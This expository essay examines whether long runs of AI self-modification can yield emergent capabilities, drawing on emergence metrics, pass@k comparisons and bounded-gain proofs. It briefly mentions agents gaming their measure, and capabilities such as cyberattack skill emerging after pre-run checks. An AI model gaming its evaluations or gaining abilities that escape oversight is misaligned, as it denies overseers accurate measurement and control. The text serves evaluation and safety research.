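# Whether Long Runs of AI Self-Modification Can Produce New Capabilities

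## The question and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself and the changed system then makes the next change. Researchers have studied the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time on paper or in toy programs. Language models have made a modest version practical. A program that wraps a language model can read its own source code, rewrite part of it, run some tests and continue from the new version. Published runs last from a few tens of these rounds to about two hundred.

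Nobody knows what thousands of rounds of self-modification would do. They might only raise scores on tasks the system could already partly do. Or the accumulated changes might produce an emergent capability, meaning an ability that the starting system lacked and that nobody built in or asked for. The difference matters for catastrophic risk, because a developer who checks for dangerous abilities only before a run would miss any that emerged during it.

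### One round

A simple coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The model reads and writes text, and the software turns the model's text into actions, such as running commands and opening files, and feeds the results back. This software, together with the prompts and any stored memory, is called the scaffold, or in many sources the harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such an agent as a pair, with $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold. A self-modification replaces $\theta_t$ with $\theta_{t+1}$, or $\Sigma_t$ with $\Sigma_{t+1}$. If the weights never change during the run, the model is called a frozen model, and whatever the run accumulates must be stored in $\Sigma$.

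Suppose the agent starts with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that can only view or overwrite a whole file. A round then goes like this:

1. The system picks a version of the agent to work from. In the first round there is only one.
2. The agent reads the logs of tasks it failed. It finds, say, that it often lost code when it rewrote a long file to change one line.
3. It proposes a remedy: an edit tool that replaces one string and leaves the rest of the file alone.
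4. It writes that tool into its own source code, which gives a second version of the agent.
5. Software outside the agent tests the new version, first on a few tasks that show whether it can still edit code at all, then on a larger set of programming problems.
6. If the new version passes, the system stores it, and later rounds may start from it.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a loop of this form, and their agents' changes included string replacement. Systems differ a good deal at the last step. A plain hill climber keeps a new version only if it beats the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every version that still runs and can still edit code, on the theory that a mediocre version may lead to a good one many rounds later.

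The model's weights stay fixed during this process, as do the programming problems, the scoring method and the rule that picks which stored version to branch from. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call whatever produces the score the evaluator, whether it is a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. They define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, since "better" means nothing without one.

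### The modification policy

A modification policy is the rule or model that determines which change to make next, given the system's current state and past results. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here, the actions are changes to the system itself.

In the coding agent above, the modification policy consists of the rule that picks a starting version, the prompt that asks for a diagnosis, and the agent that reads the logs and writes the code. The rule never changes, but the agent gains the new edit tool and uses it to write the next modification, so a good round can make later rounds better. Other systems use a separate meta agent to write modifications. Because that agent stays the same throughout, nothing learned in round 10 helps it write the modification in round 11.

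Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that gets better at coding benchmarks also gets better at modifying itself. That seems right for something like an edit tool, but less obviously right for diagnosis, since fixing a bug that someone has described is a different skill from working out what one's own scaffold lacks.

Older papers use these terms slightly differently. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist behind much of the early work, defines a learner's policy as all of its modifiable parts and calls the policy self-modifying if those parts include the learning algorithm. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) uses a narrower definition that excludes standard algorithms such as Q-learning, even though they adjust an agent's behaviour as it learns.

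### From proof to testing

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion but did not provide an algorithm for it.

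Schmidhuber supplied some in the 1990s. A learner that can edit itself can also wreck itself, so he needed a way to catch bad changes, including ones that look good at first. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe his answer, the success-story algorithm. Before each change the learner saves the old values on a stack. At certain checkpoints it computes, for each surviving batch of changes, the reward per unit of time from the start of that batch up to the present. If the figure for the newest batch does not exceed the figure for the one before it, the learner restores the old values and repeats the check on the batch that is now on top. With $R(t)$ for the total reward up to time $t$, and $t_1, \dots, t_V$ for the starting times of the surviving batches, every checkpoint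 ends with

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

In an invented example, a learner has collected 20 units of reward by time 100. It made change A at time 40, when it had 6 units, and change B at time 70, when it had 12. Its average reward per unit of time is 0.20 over its whole life, 0.23 since A and 0.27 since B, so both changes stay. Then rewards become scarce, and by time 130 the total has reached only 23. The three averages are now 0.177, 0.189 and 0.183. The learner undoes B because the average since B, though still above the lifetime average, has fallen below the average since A.

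This rule counts time spent on learning against the learner, because the clock keeps running during learning. It also credits a change with reward that arrives after later changes, so an early change can survive because it made a rewarding later one possible. Most modern loops score a new version immediately, without accounting for learning time or later reward, although an archive partly serves the same purpose by keeping earlier versions.

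In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the learner a series of increasingly difficult arithmetic functions, from $x+y$ to $(x+y-z)^8$. Each self-modification raised the probability of one instruction or parameter by 15 percent. The learner could compute the last function almost perfectly after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ on average. It executed about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. The researchers acknowledge that the method guarantees neither that reward will keep rising nor any particular speed, and that it needs an environment regular enough for early lessons to help with later tasks.

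*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) sets a far stricter condition. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function, which is a formal measure of success. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields more expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine rewrites itself only after finding such a proof, and it can change any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

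Under this condition, "leaving the code as it is" includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so a rewrite passes only if it is better than waiting for another one. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy. The proof must also account for how the change affects all the later self-changes it leads to.

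The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove to be one. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many more because the proofs are too long. Agents that run on language models face a more basic problem, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a large neural network will respond to a new tool. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool tuned for one set-up that confuses the agent in another. They call proof impossible in practice and instead test the changed agent by running it on a benchmark and looking at the score.

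Testing lets the self-modification loop run, but it gives no guarantee about later rounds. A benchmark score is a somewhat noisy measure of one version on one sample of tasks, whereas a Gödel machine's proof also covers the later changes that a rewrite makes possible. Good test results through round 80 therefore don't guarantee either success or failure at round 5,000.

### The gap in scale

Zhang and colleagues ran their system for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, that took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model access fees. At the same pace, 5,000 rounds would take nearly two and a half years. Cheaper models and more parallel work would shorten this, but the time required partly explains why no one has done such long runs yet.

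The paper leaves open whether scores would keep rising in a longer run and eventually overtake those of the best closed-source coding agents. Rising scores would not settle the separate question of whether a longer run would produce a new kind of ability.

The 1997 experiment went far past thousands of changes, but it does not answer the question, mostly because its changes were tiny. Adjusting one probability is hardly comparable to a round in which an agent designs and writes a new tool, so comparing the number of rounds in such different systems is not very informative. The outcome was also modest. After half a million self-modifications, the learner had a six-instruction program that computed the function its designers had set as the target. Toward the end, it executed self-modifying instructions less and less often because there was little left to learn, as can happen in a long run on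 a fixed list of tasks.

### Three positions

Zhang and colleagues most clearly hold the view that open-ended search can keep producing novelty. They cite a definition of open-endedness as the continued production of things that are both new and learnable to an observer. They describe their system as gathering stepping stones "along a path that unfolds into endless innovation". They offer three reasons. The archive stops the search from getting stuck on whatever looks best at the moment, better coding skill leads to better self-modification, and the agents write Python, which can express any computation. The last reason is weaker than the other two because it concerns which programs exist and not how likely a search is to find them, and even random typing can produce any program.

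The opposing view is that a system's fixed parts set a ceiling, the highest level a run can reach while those parts stay the same. Chen and colleagues come close to this view in their survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator and converges, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. They argue that even open-ended self-improvement has stayed bounded in every respect that can be measured with current evidence. It needs some contact with an external source of truth, it uses a great deal of computation, and loops that take their own output as input tend to collapse, for instance into an ever narrower range of outputs.

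Zhang and colleagues concede part of this. They call their own system "inherently limited" by its underlying language model, and suggest that future versions should also update the model by rewriting their training scripts. Both camps accept that a frozen model limits what a scaffold can do. They disagree about how far below that limit present systems are, and about what happens once the weights and the evaluator can change as well.

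A third position is that the question cannot be settled on present evidence. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold this view in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September preprint that shares its main title with the survey by Chen and colleagues. They find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But they write that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement", and they do not count repeated optimization alone as recursive improvement. The central constraints they name are the quality of feedback, interactions between successive updates, and independent validation.

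The survey by Chen and colleagues supports this position more than its conclusion might suggest. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study bounded self-refinement, so the finding that self-improvement has stayed bounded is based on few attempts at anything else. About three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so researchers have had little time to repeat or extend the experiments. Chen and colleagues also point out that the most advanced work probably happens inside the large AI companies, where outsiders can see only what the companies choose to publish.

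## How a new capability differs from a higher score

Suppose an agent fails every problem of some kind at round 1 and solves half of them at round 80. Its score has risen, but it may not have gained a new ability. The scoring method may have hidden gradual progress, or the best of 80 versions may have scored well by luck. The original agent may also have been able to solve these problems but rarely did so because it lacked a better prompt. Researchers have had much the same argument about large language models since 2022, because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as developers made the models bigger.

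### Abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They write that extrapolating from the smaller models alone would not predict such an ability. In most of their examples, scores stay near random guessing while training compute grows many times over, then rise well above that level. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent, according to figures that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite in *Large Language Models and Emergence*.

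"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes another case, which shows the risk of declaring a ceiling too early. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or its training objective. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the redesign they had suggested. A self-modifying system that has stopped improving by round 80 could likewise be permanently stuck or just need more rounds.

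### Jumps made by the scoring rule

If an agent must get all ten steps of a task right, and it succeeds at each one independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

If $p$ rises slowly and steadily over a run, a graph of completed tasks looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. An evaluator who sets 60 such tasks when $p$ is 60 percent has about a 70 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might well record the ability as absent.

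In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute sudden jumps in language models' scores to the way answers are scored. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token is correct with probability $p$ and all $L$ tokens in an answer must match, accuracy is roughly $p^L$, so steady gains in $p$ can look like a sudden jump in accuracy. They acknowledge that the tokens are not really independent, but the formula gives curves of the right shape.

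"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. It rescored GPT-3's answers to multiplication and addition problems by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. Under this metric, scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When the models were given more problems, even the smallest scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing metric. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade, which give no credit for a near miss. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a metric that would create them.

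Wei and colleagues had already conceded that exact matching can disguise gradual gains. But many of their examples are classification tasks, where the model picks one answer, so errors can't build up over a long string of tokens. Smooth metrics can also mislead, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). One such metric is the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A with complete confidence gets 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. A steadily improving Brier score may therefore show only that a model has become less confident in its wrong answers.

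Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points (seeds) and tested them on addition problems longer than any in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had mostly learned the skill and one that had not, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump, because one model happened to fail and the next size up happened to succeed.

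If long runs of self-modification vary in the same way, one run of 5,000 rounds that produced nothing new would be weak evidence of what the next one would produce. Researchers would need to repeat the run several times, which is a serious obstacle at present prices.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal change behind a jump in performance. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with versions saved throughout training. The probability that a model gave to the correct next token stayed very low, then leapt between one saved version and the next. The researchers then took attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the version after the leap and inserted them into the version before it. Patterns from 16 of the model's attention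 heads gave the earlier version most of the ability. So in these cases, something inside the model really had changed quickly.

The choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models. That seems right, though suddenness matters less for self-modification than the attention it gets would suggest. A person worried about a ten-step cyberattack cares whether the agent can finish it. If the agent's success rate on each step rises from 50 to 95 percent, its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in a thousand to about three in five, however gradual the improvement. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues offers a chance to see this coming, since an evaluator who scores each step separately could notice the rise well before the first complete attack.

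### What emergence ought to mean

Krakauer and his co-authors think both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. On their view, which they take from physics, emergence requires a new and simpler description of a system. It has nothing to do with surprise and need not be abrupt. Water consists of molecules, for example, but an engineer can ignore them and predict its flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. To count a language model's ability as emergent, they want successful performance together with a new compact representation inside the network that accounts for it. They name five typical signs, at least some of which should hold: new organization as the system grows, a phase-like change, compressed internal representations, new building blocks for encoding regularities, and skills from one task that carry over to others.

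Their example of a promising case is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. They are hesitant even about this case, because another study described the representation as closer to a "bag of heuristics" and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

They also say that a program that works only once its last piece is in place does not count as emergent just because its performance jumps when that piece is added. Self-modifying agents could easily produce jumps like this. An agent might spend forty rounds writing the parts of a debugging tool and get no benefit until the last part connects the others.

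It is also harder to call an ability new when the process that produced it was aimed at it. Quartz crystals produce a voltage under pressure, though no design, training or selection aimed at that property, whereas training shapes a language model directly toward predicting text. Similarly, if a run keeps the versions with the best coding scores and the agent gets better at coding, the run has produced what the researchers selected for. An ability that no test rewarded would be more like the quartz's voltage, since the selection did not aim at it.

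In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects to a further distinction that Krakauer and colleagues draw between emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence. They reserve the word intelligence for doing "more with less", as when physicists use one inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. They regard a system that accumulates separate skills as an assemblage of calculators. Kilov replies that human experts mostly accumulate separate skills too. For example, chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are arranged at random. He grants that people sometimes find a unifying idea, but thinks a large enough collection of narrow skills could count as general intelligence.

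This disagreement matters less for catastrophic risk than for the theory of intelligence. An agent that could take over computer networks with a thousand narrow tools would be about as dangerous as one that could do it with a single general method. It makes more sense to ask whether the agent had the ability at the start than whether the ability's internal workings are compact. Evidence of a new internal mechanism still helps, because it makes luck or a change in scoring a less likely explanation for the result.

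### Luck in choosing the best version

A run that tests many versions and reports the best one will show improvement even if no version is any better than the first. Take 80 agents of exactly equal ability, each with a true success rate of 20 percent, and give each of them 60 tasks. An agent solves 12 on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 3.1$. If $X$ is the number of tasks that one agent solves, the expected best result among the 80 is

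$$\sum_{m=1}^{60}\Big(1-\big(1-P(X\ge m)\big)^{80}\Big) \approx 19.9,$$

or about 33 percent. So the luckiest agent appears to be 13 points better than it is. A graph of the best score so far would look like progress as well. On average it would start at 20 percent, reach 28 percent after ten agents and 33 percent after eighty, rising quickly at first and then levelling off, much as one might expect from a real run.

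If researchers retest the winner on 60 new tasks, its expected score drops back to 20 percent. Testing each agent on 600 tasks would also help, since the best of the 80 would then score only about 24 percent.

A first success can also be due to luck. If each version has a 1 percent chance of solving a hard task, the probability that at least one of 80 versions solves it is 55 percent. The starting agent would have had the same chance in 80 attempts, so the success is not evidence that the modifications helped.

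### Elicitation and acquisition

Even a real improvement may be elicitation, which brings out an ability the system already had rather than adding a new one. Kilov uses a 1980 psychology experiment to show how hard people find analogies, but it also illustrates this difference. Participants read a story about a general who splits up his army and attacks a fortress from several sides at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The story suggests the solution, but only 3 of 15 participants found it on their own. In two other versions of the experiment, the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint. This taught them nothing new about rays or armies, yet 76 percent in one version and everyone in the other found at least part of the solution.

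A round of self-modification that adds "break the problem into parts" to a prompt may let a model use an ability it already has. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that short additional training can also unlock abilities that smaller models have but cannot otherwise use.

To tell elicitation from acquisition, researchers can give the starting system many attempts and compute pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, then for a single task

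$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k.$$

A starting agent that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will almost certainly fail on a single try, but it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. If the modified agent solves the same problem 60 percent of the time, the run has made the agent far more reliable at something it could already do. If the starting agent had instead failed all 1,000 times, the modified agent's success would be better evidence that the run had added an ability. Whether a model succeeds at least once in many tries is also central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

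A thousand failures do not prove that an agent cannot do something, since its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. With enough attempts, guessing will also solve nearly anything with a short answer. On a question with four options, twenty random guesses include the right answer 99.7 percent of the time. The comparison therefore needs tasks where a lucky guess is very unlikely, such as writing a program that passes a thorough set of tests, and a reliable way to recognize the good attempt.

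A new capability is harder to distinguish from a higher score when tasks are long. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success at each step has about a 62 percent chance of completing a ten-step task at least once in 1,000 attempts. With twenty steps, its chance per attempt falls to about one in a million, so the evaluator will almost surely see only failures, even though the agent can do every step. If a self-modification run then raises the chance of success at each step to 95 percent, the agent will complete the twenty-step task 36 percent of the time. Whether to call that a new capability is partly convention, but measuring the steps separately would at least show where the improvement came from.

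### Open-endedness and its observer

A single new ability could turn up in a run that then stalls. Open-endedness requires that a system keep producing things that are both novel and learnable. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the two conditions precise by imagining an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which here could be successive versions of an agent. Having seen the artifacts up to time $t$, the observer predicts the one at a later time $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error of that prediction. The system is novel if

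$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that an even less predictable artifact always comes later. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that watching for longer makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability are both needed to exclude noise. A television showing random static is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and nothing less predictable follows. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each change may surprise the observer, but the series is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

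Because the definition depends on the observer, the same system can be open-ended to one observer and not to another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn anything from the designs and a superintelligent alien might find none of them new, but an engineering student could find them both new and instructive. The observer also chooses which features to predict. In a self-modification run, an observer predicting the agent's source code might find novelty in every round, while one predicting which tasks it can solve might find none after round 10. We would learn very little about emergent capabilities from knowing that a run is open-ended with respect to source code.

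Whether a system appears open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. No finite run can show that something less predictable will always follow, so Hughes and colleagues define finite open-endedness, which holds up to some time horizon. They apply it to AdA, a game-playing agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants. For about a month of training, AdA kept gaining skills that would look new to a human observer, so it would have appeared open-ended after two weeks. After that month, the novelty began to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

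### Five tests for an emergent capability

Evaluators already have partial checklists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends four steps before claiming emergence: try a continuous score, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for an internal change that precedes the jump in performance. Self-modification requires further checks because versions inherit changes from one another and the system chooses among many versions. A convincing case for a new capability would pass the following five tests.

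1. The starting system lacks the ability even with many attempts and a variety of prompts. This is the pass@k comparison. Krakauer and colleagues complain that no one has conclusively verified the corresponding assumption for language models, that the simpler models really lack the ability.

2. The ability appears on kinds of task that played no part in choosing the changes. New tasks of the same kind are enough to expose a lucky winner, but a system can also tune itself narrowly to one kind. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, let frozen models build up tools and notes from games such as chess, and then tested them in new games against both the usual opponents and stronger ones. Where models improved, their gains against the stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

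3. The gain does not come from repairing the output format. Zhao and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They partly reset a language model, retrained it 80 times from different random seeds and gave it a four-option knowledge test. With a certain mix of training data, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, and others scored 25 percent or more. But 25 percent is what guessing gives, so a copy could gain 25 points by learning to name an option, with no knowledge of the subject at all.

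4. The ability depends on a chain of earlier changes. Researchers can remove an early change from the final version and see whether the ability goes away, or add only the last change to the starting system and see whether the ability appears. If the last change is enough, the long run was only a search for one good edit. Baherwani and colleagues' transplant of attention patterns is a similar experiment on ordinary training. In a scaffold it should be easier, since its parts are readable files, although removing a file that later code calls may break the agent for dull reasons.

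5. The starting system cannot match the result with the same amount of compute and no inherited changes. A run of 80 versions costs a lot, and that budget would also buy the original agent thousands of attempts or much longer ones. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether the modifications mattered or only the spending. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparisons do not separate what the agents gained from experience from what they gained from the compute used to develop their tools.

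An ability that fails the pass@k comparison can still be dangerous, but a thorough evaluator could have found it before the run began, unlike a new capability.

The fourth test, on chains of changes, is less strict than Krakauer and colleagues would like. The debugging tool, which works only when complete, passes the test, though they would not call the result emergent. This seems acceptable here because the tool could still let the agent do things that no check at round 1 would have found.

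### A proposed experiment

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes an experiment that would address several of these questions but has not been run. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin hypothesize that an agent can expand the set of tasks it can do by rewriting its scaffold while the model stays frozen. For example, an agent could write a script for testing code in isolation and keep it, then use it in later rounds to check patches that it previously had no way to check.

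The experiment would hold the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time:

- S0: the agent has no tools.
- S1: it can run tests.
- S2: it can also search the code or retrieve parts of it.
- S3: it can write new tools during the run and keep them for later rounds.

At each level, the researchers would measure the average gain per round and the pass@k over a fixed set of tasks. Pass@k stands in for the set of tasks the agent can solve, which nobody can observe directly. If S2 solves more tasks than S1 at the same large $k$, it can probably solve some that S1 could not, rather than just solving the same ones sooner. The researchers would also run every round, even after the agent had solved a task. Their earlier experiment dropped each task once the agent had solved it, so the remaining tasks became fewer and harder, which alone could make the gains appear to shrink.

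They predict that gains will shrink and pass@k will level off at each of the first three levels, with a higher plateau whenever a new ability extends what the agent can reach. Only at S3 could the plateau rise during a run. They say two results would prove them wrong. If pass@k is the same at all four levels, these scaffolds do not extend the agent's reach. If gains fall off at every level as they do when human programmers revise their code, the ordinary pattern of editing would explain the results, and reach would not be needed as an explanation.

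S3 is the most relevant level for emergent capabilities, because people supply the tools at S1 and S2. Comparing S3 early and late in the same run would show whether the agent's own tools had let it solve new tasks. The researchers would still need to equalize compute, because at the same $k$ the higher levels use more of it to search code and write tools. They would also need a fairly long run, because the four rounds per task in their earlier experiment leave little time to write a tool, learn when it helps and build another on top of it.

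## What mathematical arguments allow and rule out

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use a short proof about scores with a maximum to predict that gains will shrink at each fixed level of their experiment. Other proofs concern what a self-modifying system can learn, which of its changes anyone can verify, and whether it can gain information without outside help. All of them depend on assumptions that a real run may not meet.

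### Gains when the score has a maximum

Let $V_t$ be an agent's expected score after round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that round $t$ raises it by at least $\eta_t > 0$. Adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) \;=\; V_T - V_0 \;\le\; 1 - V_0,$$

because all the scores between the first and the last cancel out. The total gain can never exceed the room left at the start, however long the run. Infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero, so the gains must shrink toward zero too.

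Suppose an agent starts at 0.2 and each round closes 5 percent of the remaining gap to 1. The first round adds 0.04. After $t$ rounds the gap is $0.8 \times 0.95^t$, which is about 0.013 at round 80, so rounds 81 to 1,000 together add about 0.013, less than the first round alone.

The proof limits the total gain but not when it comes, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent starts with 0.8 of room to improve, at most 80 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, but they need not be the first 80. The agent could gain almost nothing for 4,000 rounds and then jump from 0.3 to 0.7. The theorem doesn't exclude such a late jump, which is what someone worried about long runs would most like to rule out.

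A bounded score does not limit how varied an agent's behaviour can become. A score of 0.987 on 1,000 tasks leaves 13 unsolved, and those 13 may be the only ones that require a particular ability, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar software. Acquiring that ability would raise the agent's score by at most 0.013. The agent could also acquire abilities that the test doesn't measure, with no change in its score.

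Some measures have no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. On these measures, gains can shrink toward zero while their sum passes every limit. This happens if round $t$ adds $1/t$, because $1/3 + 1/4$ is more than $1/2$, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues write that escaping a plateau needs a gain that stays above some fixed floor, so an expanding scaffold with shrinking gains "still levels off". That is true of a bounded score, where everything levels off eventually, but it does not hold in general for an unbounded one.

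| Gain in round $t$ | Gain in round 80 | Total, rounds 1–80 | Total, rounds 81–1,000 | Total, all later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95^{t-1}$ | 0.017 | 19.7 | 0.33 | almost nothing |
| $1/t$ | 0.0125 | 4.97 | 2.52 | unlimited |
| $1/t^2$ | 0.00016 | 1.63 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

All three series start with a gain of 1. At round 80, the latest gain is smaller in the $1/t$ series than in the $0.95^{t-1}$ series. Yet over the next 920 rounds, the $1/t$ series increases its total gain by half, while the other increases its total by less than 2 percent. So shrinking gains over 80 rounds do not show that a run is nearly finished. That depends on how fast the gains shrink, which is hard to measure when the scores are noisy.

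Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give other reasons to expect a plateau when the measure has no maximum. The agent may overfit a fixed set of tests, the remaining errors may get harder to fix, and the agent may learn to game the measure. They have not proved that any of these forces a plateau. They also note that gaming would corrupt the measurement rather than limit the agent.

### The ceiling for a frozen model

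In the same paper, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive a ceiling for systems whose model stays frozen. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can extend what the agent can do, but that no scaffold the model can build will exceed a maximum quality $V^*(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. It follows that the run settles at or below $V^*(\theta)$, and that only a change to the weights or the architecture can raise this limit. They say that neither assumption is a theorem and that nobody has measured either. They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions fit real agents.

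Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 always have an upper limit, so the limit's existence tells us very little unless we know whether it is, say, 0.6 or 0.99. A model that plays chess badly may still be able to write a strong chess program and call it from its scaffold, so the whole system's limit can be well above the model's unaided performance. If the scaffold can retrain the model, the assumption that the model is fixed no longer applies.

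Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best answer from several agents reaches the highest of their individual ceilings but cannot exceed it, where a ceiling is the best quality an agent can reach on any one task. Picking the best answer can still raise the average across tasks. If one agent can solve only the odd-numbered problems and another only the even-numbered ones, each averages 50 percent, while a system that runs both and can recognize a correct answer scores 100 percent. A self-modification run that developed specialized sub-agents could raise its average score in this way.

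### What a self-modifying system can learn

A rising score is useful mainly if it predicts how the system will do on new tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when that prediction stays reliable while the learner changes itself. Their answer uses four terms from learning theory:

- A hypothesis class is the set of prediction rules that a learner can choose from.
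- Its capacity, here the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A single cut-off on a line, with either side positive, can label two points in every way but not three, because no cut-off gives plus, minus, plus.
- A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for any error $\varepsilon$ and any risk of failure $\delta$, some number of examples is enough for the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee is distribution-free if the same number is enough whatever distribution the examples come from.
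- The policy-reachable envelope contains every rule that the modification policy could reach, over all the courses that the run might take.

Wang and colleagues prove that the distribution-free guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the envelope has finite capacity. Finite capacity is enough because, if the capacity is at most $K$, then with $m$ examples the gap between measured and true error is at most about $\sqrt{(K+\log(1/\delta))/m}$ for every rule in the envelope at once, so enough examples make the gap as small as one likes.

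A classical argument proves the other direction. If capacity has no limit, then for any $m$ the rules in the envelope can label some set of $2m$ points in every possible way. Suppose an adversary labels those points at random and draws each example from them with equal probability. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points. It can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least 25 percent, even though the envelope contains a rule that makes no errors. This holds for every $m$, so no number of examples is enough.

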